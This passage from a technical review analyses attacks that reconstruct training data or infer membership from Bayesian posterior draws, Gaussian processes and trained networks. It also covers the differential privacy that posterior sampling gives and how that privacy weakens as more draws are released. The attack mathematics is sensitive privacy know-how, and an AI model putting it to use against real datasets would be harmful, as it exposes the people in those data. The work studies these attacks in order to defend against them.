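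Manousakas and colleagues tested their method on three logistic regressions with 8,400 to 100,000 records and 50 to 237 dimensions. The approximation was typically best with fewer pseudo-records than dimensions. A close match to the posterior is therefore weak evidence that pseudo-records resemble real ones, even in models more complex than linear regression.

Their paper proposes pseudo-coresets as a way to protect privacy, since an ordinary coreset publishes real records. The basic method invents its records but does not guarantee privacy, because it starts from a sample of real records and follows gradients computed from the data. A separate version guarantees differential privacy by starting from synthetic records and using differentially private gradient steps. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=1/N$, this version approximated the posterior only slightly less accurately than the basic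 one. A developer could publish a pseudo-coreset made this way instead of posterior draws, and the guarantee would also cover any draws that users generated from it.

Later work has moved towards neural networks. *On Divergence Measures for Bayesian Pseudocoresets* (2022) notes that earlier tests covered only fairly easy, low-dimensional models such as logistic regression. Lee, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Variational Bayesian Pseudo-Coreset*, build pseudo-coresets for Bayesian neural networks and reduce the memory and computation required. Some of these techniques might help an attacker, but they are guided by the training data, which an attacker would not have.

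### Approximate posteriors

Wynne's evidence comes from one linear model with three parameters, an exactly known likelihood and reference-quality posterior draws. Such draws are rarely available for Bayesian neural networks, and developers usually rely on the less compute-intensive, often biased approximations that Magnusson and colleagues warn about. For example, a Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution at the peak of the posterior, while variational inference finds the distribution closest to the posterior within a simple family.

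The effect on Wynne's attack depends on the approximation. In the test-score model with a known spread around the line, a Laplace approximation is exact, so the attacker loses no information. A mean-field variational approximation treats the intercept and slope as independent, although the real posterior correlates them strongly. An attack on mean-field draws would recover the correct number of records and sum of squared IQ scores, but would give zero for the sum of the IQ scores. The attacker would conclude that the mothers had a mean IQ of 0 and a standard deviation of 101. An attacker who knew which approximation the developer used could recognize the error but couldn't correct it, because the mean-field distribution no longer determines that sum. If the developer had first shifted the IQ scores to a mean of zero, the mean-field approximation would have been exact.

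ReLU networks cause another problem because integration by parts requires the pseudo-posterior's score to change continuously with the parameters. In a ReLU network, the score jumps whenever a change in the weights switches a neuron on or off for a pseudo-record. Standard software for computing derivatives leaves out these jumps, so the attacker would minimise the wrong quantity. A smooth activation function avoids this.

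As of December 2026, there seems to be no published attack that reconstructs records from the posterior of a Bayesian neural network, or from a variational or Laplace approximation. The nearest results concern membership inference. *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?* (Galinkin, 2021) compared ordinary image classifiers with versions that use dropout, which switches off neurons at random, as a rough substitute for posterior sampling. The attacker saw only the models' outputs. On handwritten digits, membership inference was on average 69% accurate against the Bayesian versions and 63% against the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the averages were 72% and 65%. The gap varied widely, from under one percentage point for a small network on digits to 11 points for ResNet-18 on the same data. The study covered only two architectures and two datasets, so it is weak evidence about Bayesian networks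 in general.

In *How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?* (2025) and *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026), the attacker builds a posterior to perform membership inference on an ordinary model.

### Gaussian processes

Wynne's claim to be first needs qualifying, because earlier papers had described ways to extract records from Gaussian processes, which are Bayesian models whose draws are whole functions. A Gaussian process's predictions are most certain near its training records. In *Privacy-Preserving Gaussian Process Regression*, Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp (2020) point out that an attacker can exploit this by starting from many random inputs and adjusting each one to lower the predicted variance. The minima reveal some of the training inputs, although the attacker cannot tell how many others remain. *Killing four birds with one Gaussian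 process* (2018) describes using the model's outputs to set up a system of equations and solve it for the training data. Both approaches need only query access. Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp describe their attack without running it, and it should work less well on noisy or crowded data, where neighbouring minima merge. Still, these attacks aim to recover individual records, which the posterior of a linear regression on hundreds of families cannot reveal.

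*Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling* (Maciazek, 2026) tested membership inference on released draws. The training set had 10 noise-free points from a step function, and the attacker tried to determine whether it included a particular point at the jump. The attacker simulated many training sets with and without that point, then compared the average and spread of the released draws at that point with those expected from each kind of training set. In the test that varied the number of draws, the attack did no better than chance with one draw, but with many draws it came close to the success rate of an attacker who has the exact posterior. A point at a jump in noise-free data is unusually easy to detect, so one draw may reveal even less about a typical record.

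## Where do the two settings differ mathematically?

Wynne proves that the attacks on a posterior and on a point estimate both minimise a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the pseudo-data and the real data. An MMD adds up certain features of the records in each dataset and compares the totals. With a posterior, a record's features are the gradients of its log-likelihood at every plausible parameter setting, whereas a point estimate provides the gradient at only one setting, which usually determines much less about the data.

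### Comparing datasets by their features

A feature map $\varphi$ turns each record into a list of numbers. The MMD between the real data and a weighted pseudo-dataset is the distance between their total features:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P_X,P_{w,Z})=\Bigl\|\sum_{n=1}^{N}\varphi(x_n)-\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,\varphi(z_m)\Bigr\|.$$

Most papers compare averages, hence "mean" in the name. Wynne compares totals so that the number of records counts too.

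Summed over a dataset, $\varphi(x)=(1,x,x^2)$ gives the count, the sum and the sum of squares. The total is (3, 15, 101) for {2, 4, 9} and (3, 15, 75) for {5, 5, 5}, so the distance between them is 26. The dataset {1, 6, 8} also has the total (3, 15, 101), so its distance from {2, 4, 9} is zero. Adding $x^3$ as a fourth feature separates these two, because the cubes sum to 729 for {1, 6, 8} and 801 for {2, 4, 9}. Even then, two weighted pseudo-records can match {2, 4, 9} on all four features: about 2.67 with a weight of 1.84 and 8.72 with a weight of 1.16.

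The squared distance can be written using only inner products of features, $k(x,x')=\langle\varphi(x),\varphi(x')\rangle$. This function, called the kernel, measures how similar two records are. Software can often compute it without listing the features, even when there are infinitely many.

The kernel determines which datasets the MMD can distinguish. With a polynomial kernel of degree $p$, the MMD between two distributions is zero exactly when their first $p$ moments agree, as *Semi-Parametric Uncertainty Bounds for Binary Classification* (2019) notes. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) defines a kernel as characteristic if different probability distributions always have different average features. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$, is characteristic because its features include every moment. But a rapidly shrinking factor scales the higher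 moments towards zero, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) points out. Two datasets that differ only in their high moments therefore have a very small MMD, and an attacker with noisy estimates may be unable to distinguish them.

### The two theorems

For a posterior, the proof starts from the difference between the real score and the pseudo-posterior's score. The parameter prior appears in both and cancels:

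$$s_X(\theta)-s_{w,Z}(\theta)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log l(\theta,x_n)-\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\nabla_\theta\log l(\theta,z_m).$$

The right-hand side is a difference between two feature totals if the feature of a record $x$ is the whole function $\theta\mapsto\nabla_\theta\log l(\theta,x)$. Now square the length of both sides and average over the posterior. The left becomes twice the Fisher divergence and the right becomes a squared MMD, so

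$$\mathrm{FD}(\pi_X,\pi_{w,Z})=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{MMD}_k(P_X,P_{w,Z})^2,\qquad k(x,x')=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_X}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log l(\theta,x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log l(\theta,x')\bigr].$$

For a point estimate $\theta^*$, write $\mathcal{L}$ for the total loss plus the regulariser. The regulariser cancels in the same way:

$$\bigl\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,X)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,w,Z)\bigr\|=\mathrm{MMD}_k(P_X,P_{w,Z}),\qquad k(x,x')=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,x)\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,x').$$

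The attacker cannot compute the gradient over the real data, but if training has converged, that gradient is zero and the attacker can minimise $\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta^*,w,Z)\|$ alone.

The Gaussian model of the numbers 2, 4 and 9 shows the difference. Its posterior has mean 3.75 and variance 0.25. For pseudo-data with total weight $W$ and weighted sum $S$, the first theorem gives

$$\mathrm{FD}=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(3.75\,(W+1)-S\bigr)^2+0.25\,(3-W)^2\Bigr].$$

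The first term is the square of the point objective at $\theta^*=3.75$, which has the same value for three records with a sum of 15 as for seven with a sum of 30. The second term comes from the width of the posterior and is zero only for three records, and the divergence for the seven records is 2.

The kernel in the first theorem predates the attack. Campbell and Broderick (2017) used it in *Automated Scalable Bayesian Inference via Hilbert Coresets* to choose coresets for faster sampling. Ideally they would have averaged over the posterior, but computing the posterior was the task they wanted to speed up, so they suggested averaging over substitutes such as a Laplace approximation.

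Wynne (2023) had already linked the MMD to a distance between posteriors in *Bayes Hilbert Spaces for Posterior Approximation*. That distance compares log-likelihoods after subtracting their averages, rather than gradients. Subtracting the average and taking the gradient both remove the unknown normalising constant, but the integration by parts that makes the attack possible works only with gradients.

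### Shrinking the posterior to a point

Wynne derives the point objective by putting all the posterior's probability on $\theta^*$, which reduces the average over the posterior to a single term, and replacing the log-posterior with the training loss. However, an attacker cannot run score matching with the point estimate as the only draw. In the Gaussian example, score matching estimates the number of records as $1/v-1$, where $v$ is the variance of the draws. A single draw has zero variance, so the estimate would be infinite.

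Lowering the temperature, a route that Wynne does not take, avoids this problem. Suppose the posterior is proportional to $\exp(-\mathcal{L}(\theta,X)/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the temperature in Sablayrolles and colleagues' model of training. The score-matching objective $J$, multiplied by $\tau^2$, is then

$$\tau^2J(w,Z)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac12\bigl\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta,w,Z)\bigr\|^2-\tau\,\operatorname{tr}\nabla_\theta^2\mathcal{L}(\theta,w,Z)\Bigr].$$

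If the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, the draws gather there as $\tau$ approaches zero. The second term, which contains the curvature of the pseudo-data's loss, vanishes and leaves half the square of the point objective. In the posterior attack, this term favours pseudo-data that produce a sharply peaked posterior, so a pseudo-data set that is too small cannot explain the draws. The point objective lacks this term, so it does not rule out such sets.

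### Good draws or converged training

The point objective assumes that the gradient over the real data is zero, which may not be true if training stops early. If training on 2, 4 and 9 stopped at 3.7, an attacker who knew there were three records would calculate a sum of 11.1 instead of 15.

Large networks can be much further from convergence. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the size of the gradient during training. With good optimisers, it fell on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. It hardly fell for GPT-2, another language model, and it rose on the photograph collection ImageNet, although training was still progressing steadily. In such cases the real records do not solve the attacker's equation, and false records may fit it better.

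The gradient of the log posterior averages to zero over any smooth posterior that falls to zero at its edges, but it need not be zero at an individual draw. Instead of relying on a zero gradient, the attacker needs draws that represent the posterior well.

### Counting the equations

The gradient of a model with $D$ parameters has $D$ entries, so a converged point estimate gives the attacker $D$ equations. Wynne does not state the resulting limit, but a short argument shows that no such kernel can be characteristic on an unlimited range of records. Take any $D+2$ different records and look for coefficients $c_i$ that satisfy

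$$\sum_{i=1}^{D+2}c_i\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,x_i)=0,\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{D+2}c_i=0.$$

These are $D+1$ equations in $D+2$ unknowns, so they have a nonzero solution. The records with positive coefficients form one dataset and those with negative coefficients form another, with the absolute values of the coefficients as weights. The two datasets share no records but have the same total weight, and the MMD between them is zero. Such a pair exists because the kernel has rank at most $D$.

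Reconstruction may still be possible despite this limit, because the limit concerns weighted datasets of any size, while a network may have millions of parameters and only a hundred training records. By Iurada and colleagues' threshold, the equations can be enough for reconstruction when there are many more parameters than unknown values in the data. Tansley and colleagues prove their recovery guarantee by comparing the kernel of a random-features network with its infinite-width limit, which can separate all datasets of records of the same fixed length. The two kernels differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every pair of such records once the width exceeds roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$, up to constants and logarithms.

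Extra parameters expose more features of the training data only if they supply new equations. Wynne concludes that wider and deeper networks expose more features, but the two-layer linear networks that Shen and colleagues analysed reveal only a single weighted sum, however wide they are.

With a posterior, the Fisher divergence is zero only if the feature totals agree over the posterior's whole support. How much this condition adds depends on the model. In the Gaussian example, the totals are the lines $15-3\theta$ and $S-W\theta$, and two points determine a line, so the kernel's rank rises only from 1 to 2. For the model of children's test scores, it rises from at most 3 to 6. In general, a model with a sufficient statistic of fixed size has a posterior kernel of finite rank, which cannot separate all datasets either.

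Wynne's examples are all Gaussian models, but logistic regression shows how large the gap can become. Suppose the model has one weight $\theta$ and no intercept, and gives the label $y=\pm1$ of a record with input $s$ the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta ys})$. The log-likelihood of the dataset is

$$\frac{\theta}{2}\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_ns_n-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\Bigl(2\cosh\frac{\theta s_n}{2}\Bigr).$$

Expanding the second sum in powers of $\theta$ gives infinitely many sums: $\sum s_n^2$, $\sum s_n^4$, $\sum s_n^6$ and so on. Together they determine the size of every non-zero input, so the exact posterior reveals each of those sizes however many records there are, while the point estimate gives one equation.

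The signs and labels can still be ambiguous. For example, the inputs 2, 1 and 1 have the same likelihood with labels +1, −1 and −1 as with all three labels reversed, so the two datasets have the same posterior under any parameter prior. A kernel can have infinite rank and still not be characteristic.

An attacker with a limited number of draws would recover far less than the exact posterior determines. With $K$ draws, the estimated kernel has rank at most $KD$, and the higher powers may affect the posterior too little to measure. Small coresets can also match a posterior closely. *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations* (2018) notes that, with Campbell and Broderick's algorithms, a version of the Fisher distance falls exponentially as the number of weighted records grows.

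### The empty solution

Without a regulariser, the point objective is $\|\sum_m w_m\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,z_m)\|$. It is zero when every weight is zero, so an empty dataset is a perfect solution. Fixing the weights at 1 does not solve the problem if the loss is squared error, because an attacker could choose any inputs and use the model's own predictions as their outputs. The model would then fit every invented record perfectly, so all the gradients would be zero.

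The posterior objective excludes the empty dataset. With zero weights, the pseudo-posterior is the parameter prior, and its divergence from the real posterior is positive unless the data left the prior unchanged. In the Gaussian example, this divergence is about 8.2. The objective also generally excludes arbitrary inputs labelled with the model's predictions, because their gradients are zero at $\theta^*$ but not away from it.

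A regulariser with a nonzero gradient at $\theta^*$ removes the empty solution from the point objective too, because the pseudo-data must balance that gradient. With weight decay of strength $\mu$, an empty dataset leaves an error of $\mu\|\theta^*\|$. The substitution therefore leads directly to Buzaglo and colleagues' weight-decay attack. Wynne presents the original attack by Haim and colleagues as another consequence of the substitution, but the theory behind that attack has no regulariser, so the substitution alone would allow the empty solution. The attack needs the maximum-margin theorem to put the weights on one side of the equation.

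### Releases between a point and a posterior

Some releases contain more than a point estimate but less than a posterior. Wynne does not discuss them, but the same reasoning applies to the extra information they contain. The table gives the number of equations available for a model with $D$ parameters.

| Release | Equations, at most | Does an empty dataset fit without a regulariser? |
|---|---|---|
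| One converged point estimate | $D$ | Yes |
| Ensemble of $K$ converged models | $KD$ | Yes |
| $K+1$ consecutive checkpoints | $KD$ | No, unless the weights never moved |
| Point estimate with its full curvature matrix | $D(D+3)/2$ | No |
| Exact posterior | No general limit | No |

Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. If the developer uses plain gradient descent on the full dataset, the change between two consecutive checkpoints, divided by the step size, is the negative gradient at the earlier one. For example, training on the records 2, 4 and 9 with a step size of 0.1 moves the parameter from 0 to 1.5 and then to 2.4, so the gradients are −15 at 0 and −9 at 1.5. In this model the gradient is $(N+1)\theta-S$, so the attacker can solve for the number of records, $N=3$, and their sum, $S=15$. Three early checkpoints reveal as much as the exact posterior, even if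 training has not converged.

Real checkpoints are often thousands of steps apart, and each step may use only a small batch of records, so the attacker sees only the total change in the weights. Tansley and colleagues study this case when they use the starting and final weights. They try to account for the whole change with gradients at the final weights, which is exact for random-features networks but only approximate when the gradients change during training.

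An ensemble is a group of models trained separately, here on the same data. In a linear regression with a unique best fit, all the converged members are identical, so publishing more of them adds no information. Neural networks usually reach different weights from different starting points, so each member supplies its own equations. However, each member is at a minimum of the loss and is not a posterior draw. The spread between members reflects the starting points and the shape of the loss, so score matching would give a wrong estimate of the number of records.

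A Laplace approximation consists of the weights and the curvature matrix at those weights. In the Gaussian example, the curvature is $N+1=4$, which reveals the number of records. In the test-score model, the approximation determines all six sums, as the exact posterior does. In the logistic example, the approximation gives two equations, while the exact posterior gives infinitely many. The full curvature matrix of a network with a million parameters has about 500 billion distinct entries, so a practical release would have to simplify it, for example by keeping only the diagonal.

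The temperature argument leads to the same conclusion. When $\tau$ is small but nonzero, many pseudo-datasets may still make the gradient at $\theta^*$ zero. Among these, the next-largest term of the objective favours those whose curvature matches that of the real data.

### Does a larger norm protect larger datasets?

Attacks usually recover a smaller share of a larger training set. Wynne attributes this to the norm of the real data, meaning the length of its total feature. On this account, a larger norm makes the target more complex and harder to approximate. The paper gives the squared norm as $\sum_n k(x_n,x_n)$ and argues that it grows without limit as records are added. But squaring a sum also produces a term for each pair of different records, and the printed formula leaves these out. The full expression is

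$$\Bigl\|\sum_{n=1}^{N}\varphi(x_n)\Bigr\|^2=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{n'=1}^{N}k(x_n,x_{n'}).$$

For the records 2, 4 and 9 under the Gaussian posterior, the printed formula gives 31.4 and the full one gives 16.3. With $N$ records and a posterior mean of $\mu$, the full squared norm is $N^2/(N+1)+\mu^2$. This still grows roughly in proportion to $N$, so the claim that the norm grows still holds in this model after the correction.

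The claim fails for point estimates. At an unregularised optimum the records' gradients sum to zero, so the norm is zero for any number of records. With a regulariser, the norm equals the size of the regulariser's gradient. In the Gaussian example the norm is 3.75, and with more records it would settle near the size of the data's mean. Yet Wynne uses the growing norm to explain the experiments of Haim, Buzaglo, Loo and their colleagues, who all attacked point estimates.

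A large norm can still slow a search that starts with too little total weight, as Wynne notes, but the attacker can start with larger weights. The number of unknowns better explains the experiments on point estimates, because each additional record adds unknowns but no equations. It also fits the threshold that Iurada and colleagues found. For a Bayesian model, training on every record twice would help separate the two explanations, because duplication increases the norm without adding new values to recover.

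## Does random sampling from the posterior protect the data?

A posterior draw is random, and changing one record usually shifts its distribution only slightly. Under certain conditions, publishing a single draw is therefore differentially private without added noise. Each further draw weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only individual records, while the attack in Wynne's experiment recovered totals over the whole dataset.

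### Privacy without added noise

Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, and Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015), in *Privacy for Free*, proved versions of this result. Take two datasets $X$ and $X'$ that differ in one record, which is $x$ in the first and $x'$ in the second. Dividing one posterior by the other cancels the prior and all the shared records:

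$$\frac{\pi(\theta\mid X)}{\pi(\theta\mid X')}=\frac{l(\theta,x)}{l(\theta,x')}\cdot\frac{Z(X')}{Z(X)},\qquad Z(X)=\int\pi_0(\theta)\prod_{n=1}^{N}l(\theta,x_n)\,d\theta.$$

If the log-likelihoods of any two possible records differ by at most $L$ for all parameter values, the first fraction is at most $e^L$. The integrands in the second fraction also differ by a factor of at most $e^L$, so the same bound applies to that fraction. The whole ratio is therefore at most $e^{2L}$, which gives pure differential privacy with $\varepsilon=2L$ under any parameter prior. Wang and colleagues instead assume that every log-likelihood lies between $-B$ and $B$. The log-likelihoods of two records can then differ by up to $2B$, which gives $\varepsilon=4B$.

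For example, suppose the unknown share of "yes" answers in a yes/no survey is between 0.1 and 0.9. At either extreme, one answer is nine times as likely as the other, so $L=\log 9\approx2.2$ and $\varepsilon\approx4.4$. This is a weak guarantee, and adding respondents doesn't improve it, because pure differential privacy covers even draws that almost never occur.

Anything a user computes from a differentially private release has the same privacy guarantee. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use this to answer an unlimited number of questions about a dataset. They take one set of samples from the posterior and compute every answer from it, so further answers reveal nothing about the data beyond what the samples already reveal.

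Releasing an exact optimum provides no such guarantee. If replacing a record moves the optimum, the probability of releasing the old value falls from 1 to 0, and no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the ratio of those probabilities.

### Gaussian models and Rényi divergence

With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the log-likelihoods of $x$ and $x'$ differ by $(x-x')\theta$ plus a constant. This grows without limit as $\theta$ does, even if all the data lie between −1 and 1, so there is no finite $L$. The values of $\theta$ that cause the problem have almost no posterior probability, which suggests averaging the ratio of the two posteriors instead of capping it. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha>1$ does this:

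$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}\Bigr)^{\alpha-1}\Bigr].$$

Higher orders give more weight to large ratios, and as $\alpha$ goes to infinity the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio, which pure differential privacy bounds. If the divergence is at most $D$ for every pair of neighbouring datasets, in both directions, the release is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private with $\varepsilon=D+\log(1/\delta)/(\alpha-1)$.

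Zhou and Liu (2026), in *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling*, give an exact formula for this divergence between two posteriors. Let $c(\theta)$ be the log of the likelihood ratio, $\log l(\theta,x)-\log l(\theta,x')$. The ratio of the two integrals above is the average of $e^{-c(\theta)}$ over the first posterior. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$D_\alpha=\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_X}\bigl[e^{-c(\theta)}\bigr]+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_X}\bigl[e^{(\alpha-1)c(\theta)}\bigr].$$

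The privacy of a draw therefore depends only on how $c(\theta)$ varies over the posterior. Adding a constant to $c$ does not affect privacy, because the resulting changes in the two terms cancel.

In the Gaussian mean model with a standard normal prior, the posterior has variance $1/(N+1)$, so $c(\theta)$ is itself Gaussian, with variance $(x-x')^2/(N+1)$. The formula then reduces to

$$D_\alpha=\frac{\alpha\,(x-x')^2}{2(N+1)}.$$

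If the data lie between −1 and 1, the divergence is at most $2\alpha/(N+1)$. This bound is about $0.0046\alpha$ for 434 records and falls as the dataset grows.

The next table gives Zhou and Liu's bounds for one draw from each of several models when one record changes. In the regressions, each input vector has length at most $R$, the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance $v$, and the linear regression has known noise variance 1.

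| Model | What changes | Largest divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no survey, share between 0.1 and 0.9 | One answer | 3.03 at order 2, below 4.4 at every order |
| Gaussian mean, data in [−1, 1] | One value | $2\alpha/(N+1)$ |
| Logistic regression | One label | $\alpha R^2v/2$ |
| Logistic regression | One whole record | $2\alpha R^2v$ |
| Linear regression, outputs in [−1, 1] | One output | $2\alpha R^2v$ |

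The regression bounds do not improve with more records, because they must hold for every possible dataset. For example, if all but one of the records in a linear regression have inputs of zero, the remaining record is the only evidence about the weights, however many records there are. A typical dataset would leak much less. When the inputs change as well as the output, Zhou and Liu's bound for linear regression requires a narrow prior and gets worse as records are added.

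The privacy guarantee also depends on restricting the parameters. Geumlek, Song and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy Mechanisms for Posterior Sampling*, studied the yes/no survey with no limits on the share of "yes" answers. Under a uniform prior, the divergence is finite only for orders below 2. If nobody answered "yes", draws of the share can fall very close to zero, but a single "yes" makes such draws far less likely. With orders below 2 and $\delta=0.001$, the conversion above gives an $\varepsilon$ of more than 6.9 for any number of respondents.

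### From one draw to 1,000

Publishing several independent draws multiplies their probability ratios, so their Rényi divergences add. In the Gaussian mean model with 434 records, 1,000 draws have a divergence of up to $4.6\alpha$. This table shows how this affects the guarantee and what an attacker can learn.

| Draws | $\varepsilon$ at $\delta=0.001$ | Telling −1 from 1 | Typical error in the sum | Typical error in $N$ |
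|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 51.9% | 21 | no estimate |
| 10 | 1.2 | 56% | 6.6 | 47% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 68% | 2.1 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 15.9 | 93.5% | 0.66 | 4.5% |

The second column uses the best order for each number of draws. The third column gives the success rate of an attacker who knows every record but one and has to decide whether that record is −1 or 1, when both values are equally likely beforehand. The error in the sum assumes that the attacker knows $N$.

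Changing one record from −1 to 1 changes the sum by 2. A single draw gives the sum only to within about 21, so the random error hides the change. Averaging 1,000 draws cuts the error to 0.66, which is small enough to reveal it. $\varepsilon$ stays below 1 for at most seven draws.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues calculate that, under pure differential privacy, each draw would add $2L$ to $\varepsilon$. With Rényi divergence, $\varepsilon$ at first grows roughly with the square root of the number of draws, so it is only about three times as large for ten draws as for one.

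The last column is the same kind of result as Wynne's reconstruction from 1,000 draws. Recovering the number of records to within 4.5%, or about 19 of 434, is consistent with the guarantee, because replacing a record leaves that number unchanged. Even if the neighbouring dataset has one fewer record, the draws barely reveal the difference. Zhou and Liu separate the effect of a missing record on the posterior's width from its effect on the mean. An attacker who estimates the number of records from the width cannot distinguish 434 from 433, because the change in width adds only about $0.0000013\alpha$ to the divergence per draw, or $0.0013\alpha$ for 1,000 draws.

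The attacker can therefore learn a dataset's size and averages while every individual record stays well protected. But by 1,000 draws, the protection for individual records is weak too.

Zhou and Liu's regression bounds give no finite guarantee for Wynne's regression of children's test scores, because its flat prior corresponds to an infinite $v$ and its noise level is unknown.

### One draw, the optimum or the full posterior

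Anyone who has the exact posterior can generate as many draws as they like and find its maximum. Publishing the posterior therefore reveals at least as much as publishing draws from it or its maximum.

In the Gaussian mean model with a public $N$, the optimum determines the whole posterior, so anyone who has the optimum can also simulate draws. A single draw is the optimum plus random noise whose size does not depend on the data, so it reveals less than the optimum does.

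That reasoning fails when the posterior's width depends on private data. Wynne's two pairs of points, {(0,0), (1,1)} and {(1,1), (2,2)}, differ in one record but have the same optimum. But with a flat prior and noise variance 1, the intercept's posterior variance is 1 for the first dataset and 5 for the second. A draw with an intercept of 4 is about 270 times as likely under the second, so a single random draw can help distinguish these two datasets, which the optimum can't do.

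A finite set of draws only approximates the posterior, and a single draw does not determine the optimum. Differential privacy limits what a draw can reveal in the worst case, but for some pairs of datasets a draw may still reveal at least as much as the optimum does.

### Gaussian processes leak in two ways

Maciazek analysed the same problem for Gaussian processes when the inputs and outputs are both private. Releasing one function sampled from the posterior counts as a single draw, however many points a user evaluates it at. The posterior mean depends on both inputs and outputs, while the posterior covariance depends only on the inputs, because uncertainty falls near every training record.

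The guarantee has a separate term for each leak. Let $s^2$ be the prior variance of the function and $r^2$ the assumed noise variance divided by $s^2$. A larger $r$ means stronger regularisation, since the model relies less on each record. Let $V$ be the largest share of the prior variance that can remain at any point after training on all but one record, and let $t=V/r^2$. For orders between 1 and $1+1/t$, Maciazek proves that

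$$D_\alpha\;\le\;-\frac{1}{2(\alpha-1)}\log\Bigl(1-\frac{\alpha(\alpha-1)t^2}{1+t}\Bigr)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{1+t}{1-(\alpha-1)t}\cdot\frac{\Delta^2}{s^2}.$$

The first term bounds the leak through the covariance, and the second bounds the leak through the mean, where $\Delta$ measures how far replacing one record can move the mean function. Increasing $s$ with $r$ fixed makes the draws more variable, which shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. An attacker who knows $s$ can divide by it and still see where the function varies less than it should.

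Regularisation reduces both leaks. At order 1.5 with $V=1$, raising $r$ from 1 to 10 cuts the first term from 0.47 to about 0.00007. This is because stronger regularisation keeps the variance at a training record closer to the prior variance. With a single record, the ratio of the two is $r^2/(1+r^2)$, which is about 1% when $r=0.1$, making the record's location clear, and 99% when $r=10$, hiding it.

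When parameters are sampled from the posterior, regularisation reduces each record's influence and leaves more randomness in the draws. But in ordinary networks, weight decay made reconstruction easier, because it made the attacker's equation hold at the trained weights.

Adding data does not remove the covariance leak if $r$ stays fixed. In Maciazek's worst case, all the shared records have the same input, and the last record has either that input or a different one. However many shared records there are, predictions at the different input remain uncertain unless the last record has that input. If the inputs are public, the covariance is the same for both datasets, so this leak disappears.

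Results from the earlier membership test on the step function were consistent with this analysis. A single draw revealed nothing about membership when $r=1$ and $s=2$, but was enough to reveal it under weaker regularisation. Increasing $s$ alone left some signal, while increasing $r$ reduced the attack to chance. The attack was close to chance wherever the guarantee gave an $\varepsilon$ below 10. However, this attacker did not know the other training records, and differential privacy must also protect against one who does.

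More draws strengthen the attack, so the developer has to limit them. For a budget of $\varepsilon=10$ and 100 records, Maciazek calculates that some settings allow no draws and others allow hundreds. The highest limits require strong regularisation or additional assumptions about the data.

Regularising for privacy can make the draws less accurate. One test used 100 noisy observations on a line to find where an unknown function was above zero. When the noise was small relative to the function, the most accurate settings had an $\varepsilon$ of 2,460, and requiring $\varepsilon<9$ increased the prediction loss by 116%. When the noise was 1.5 times as large as the function, the most accurate settings already had an $\varepsilon$ of 22, and the same requirement increased the loss by only 5.9%. At every noise level, the region found from one private draw overlapped the true region about 8% to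 11% less than the non-private estimate did. Because this gap was similar across noise levels, much of it may come from relying on one random draw.

Maciazek also mapped expensive areas in London using house prices from 4,390 small zones, with $\varepsilon=9$. The private draws showed the large expensive area in the centre but missed or blurred some smaller ones outside it. In theory, if $r$ grows at the right rate as data are added, $\varepsilon$ and the prediction error both go to zero, so the trade-off disappears for large datasets.

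### How useful is a protected draw?

Chen and colleagues object that one posterior draw is of little use in most Bayesian work. A statistician usually wants the posterior because it shows how uncertain the estimate is, and a single draw does not.

A single posterior draw is a better estimate than it might seem. Wang and colleagues prove that in well-behaved models with plenty of data, its squared error is on average twice that of the best estimator, so using one draw loses about as much accuracy as discarding half the data.

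Developers who need a stronger guarantee can reduce the data's influence. Wang and colleagues multiply the log-likelihood and the log-prior by $\varepsilon/4B$ before sampling, which makes the posterior wider. The squared error is then $1+4B/\varepsilon$ times that of the best estimator. For the survey with shares between 0.1 and 0.9, $B$ is about 2.3, so the error at $\varepsilon=1$ is about 10 times as large. Geumlek and colleagues instead reduce the weight of the data alone or strengthen the prior, which can achieve any required Rényi guarantee for the models they study.

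Chen and colleagues propose publishing a private description of the whole posterior, from which users can generate draws without further privacy loss. In the Gaussian mean model, for example, a developer can average the seven draws that an $\varepsilon$ of 1 allows and publish the result, which is typically only 0.38 posterior standard deviations from the posterior mean. Users who know $N$ also know the posterior's width, so they can generate any number of approximate posterior draws around the published average. Chen and colleagues give efficient private algorithms for estimating the posterior means of Gaussian and linear regression models with many dimensions. In theory, the algorithms' error approaches the lowest possible without privacy as the dataset grows.

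### Unbounded data and approximate samplers

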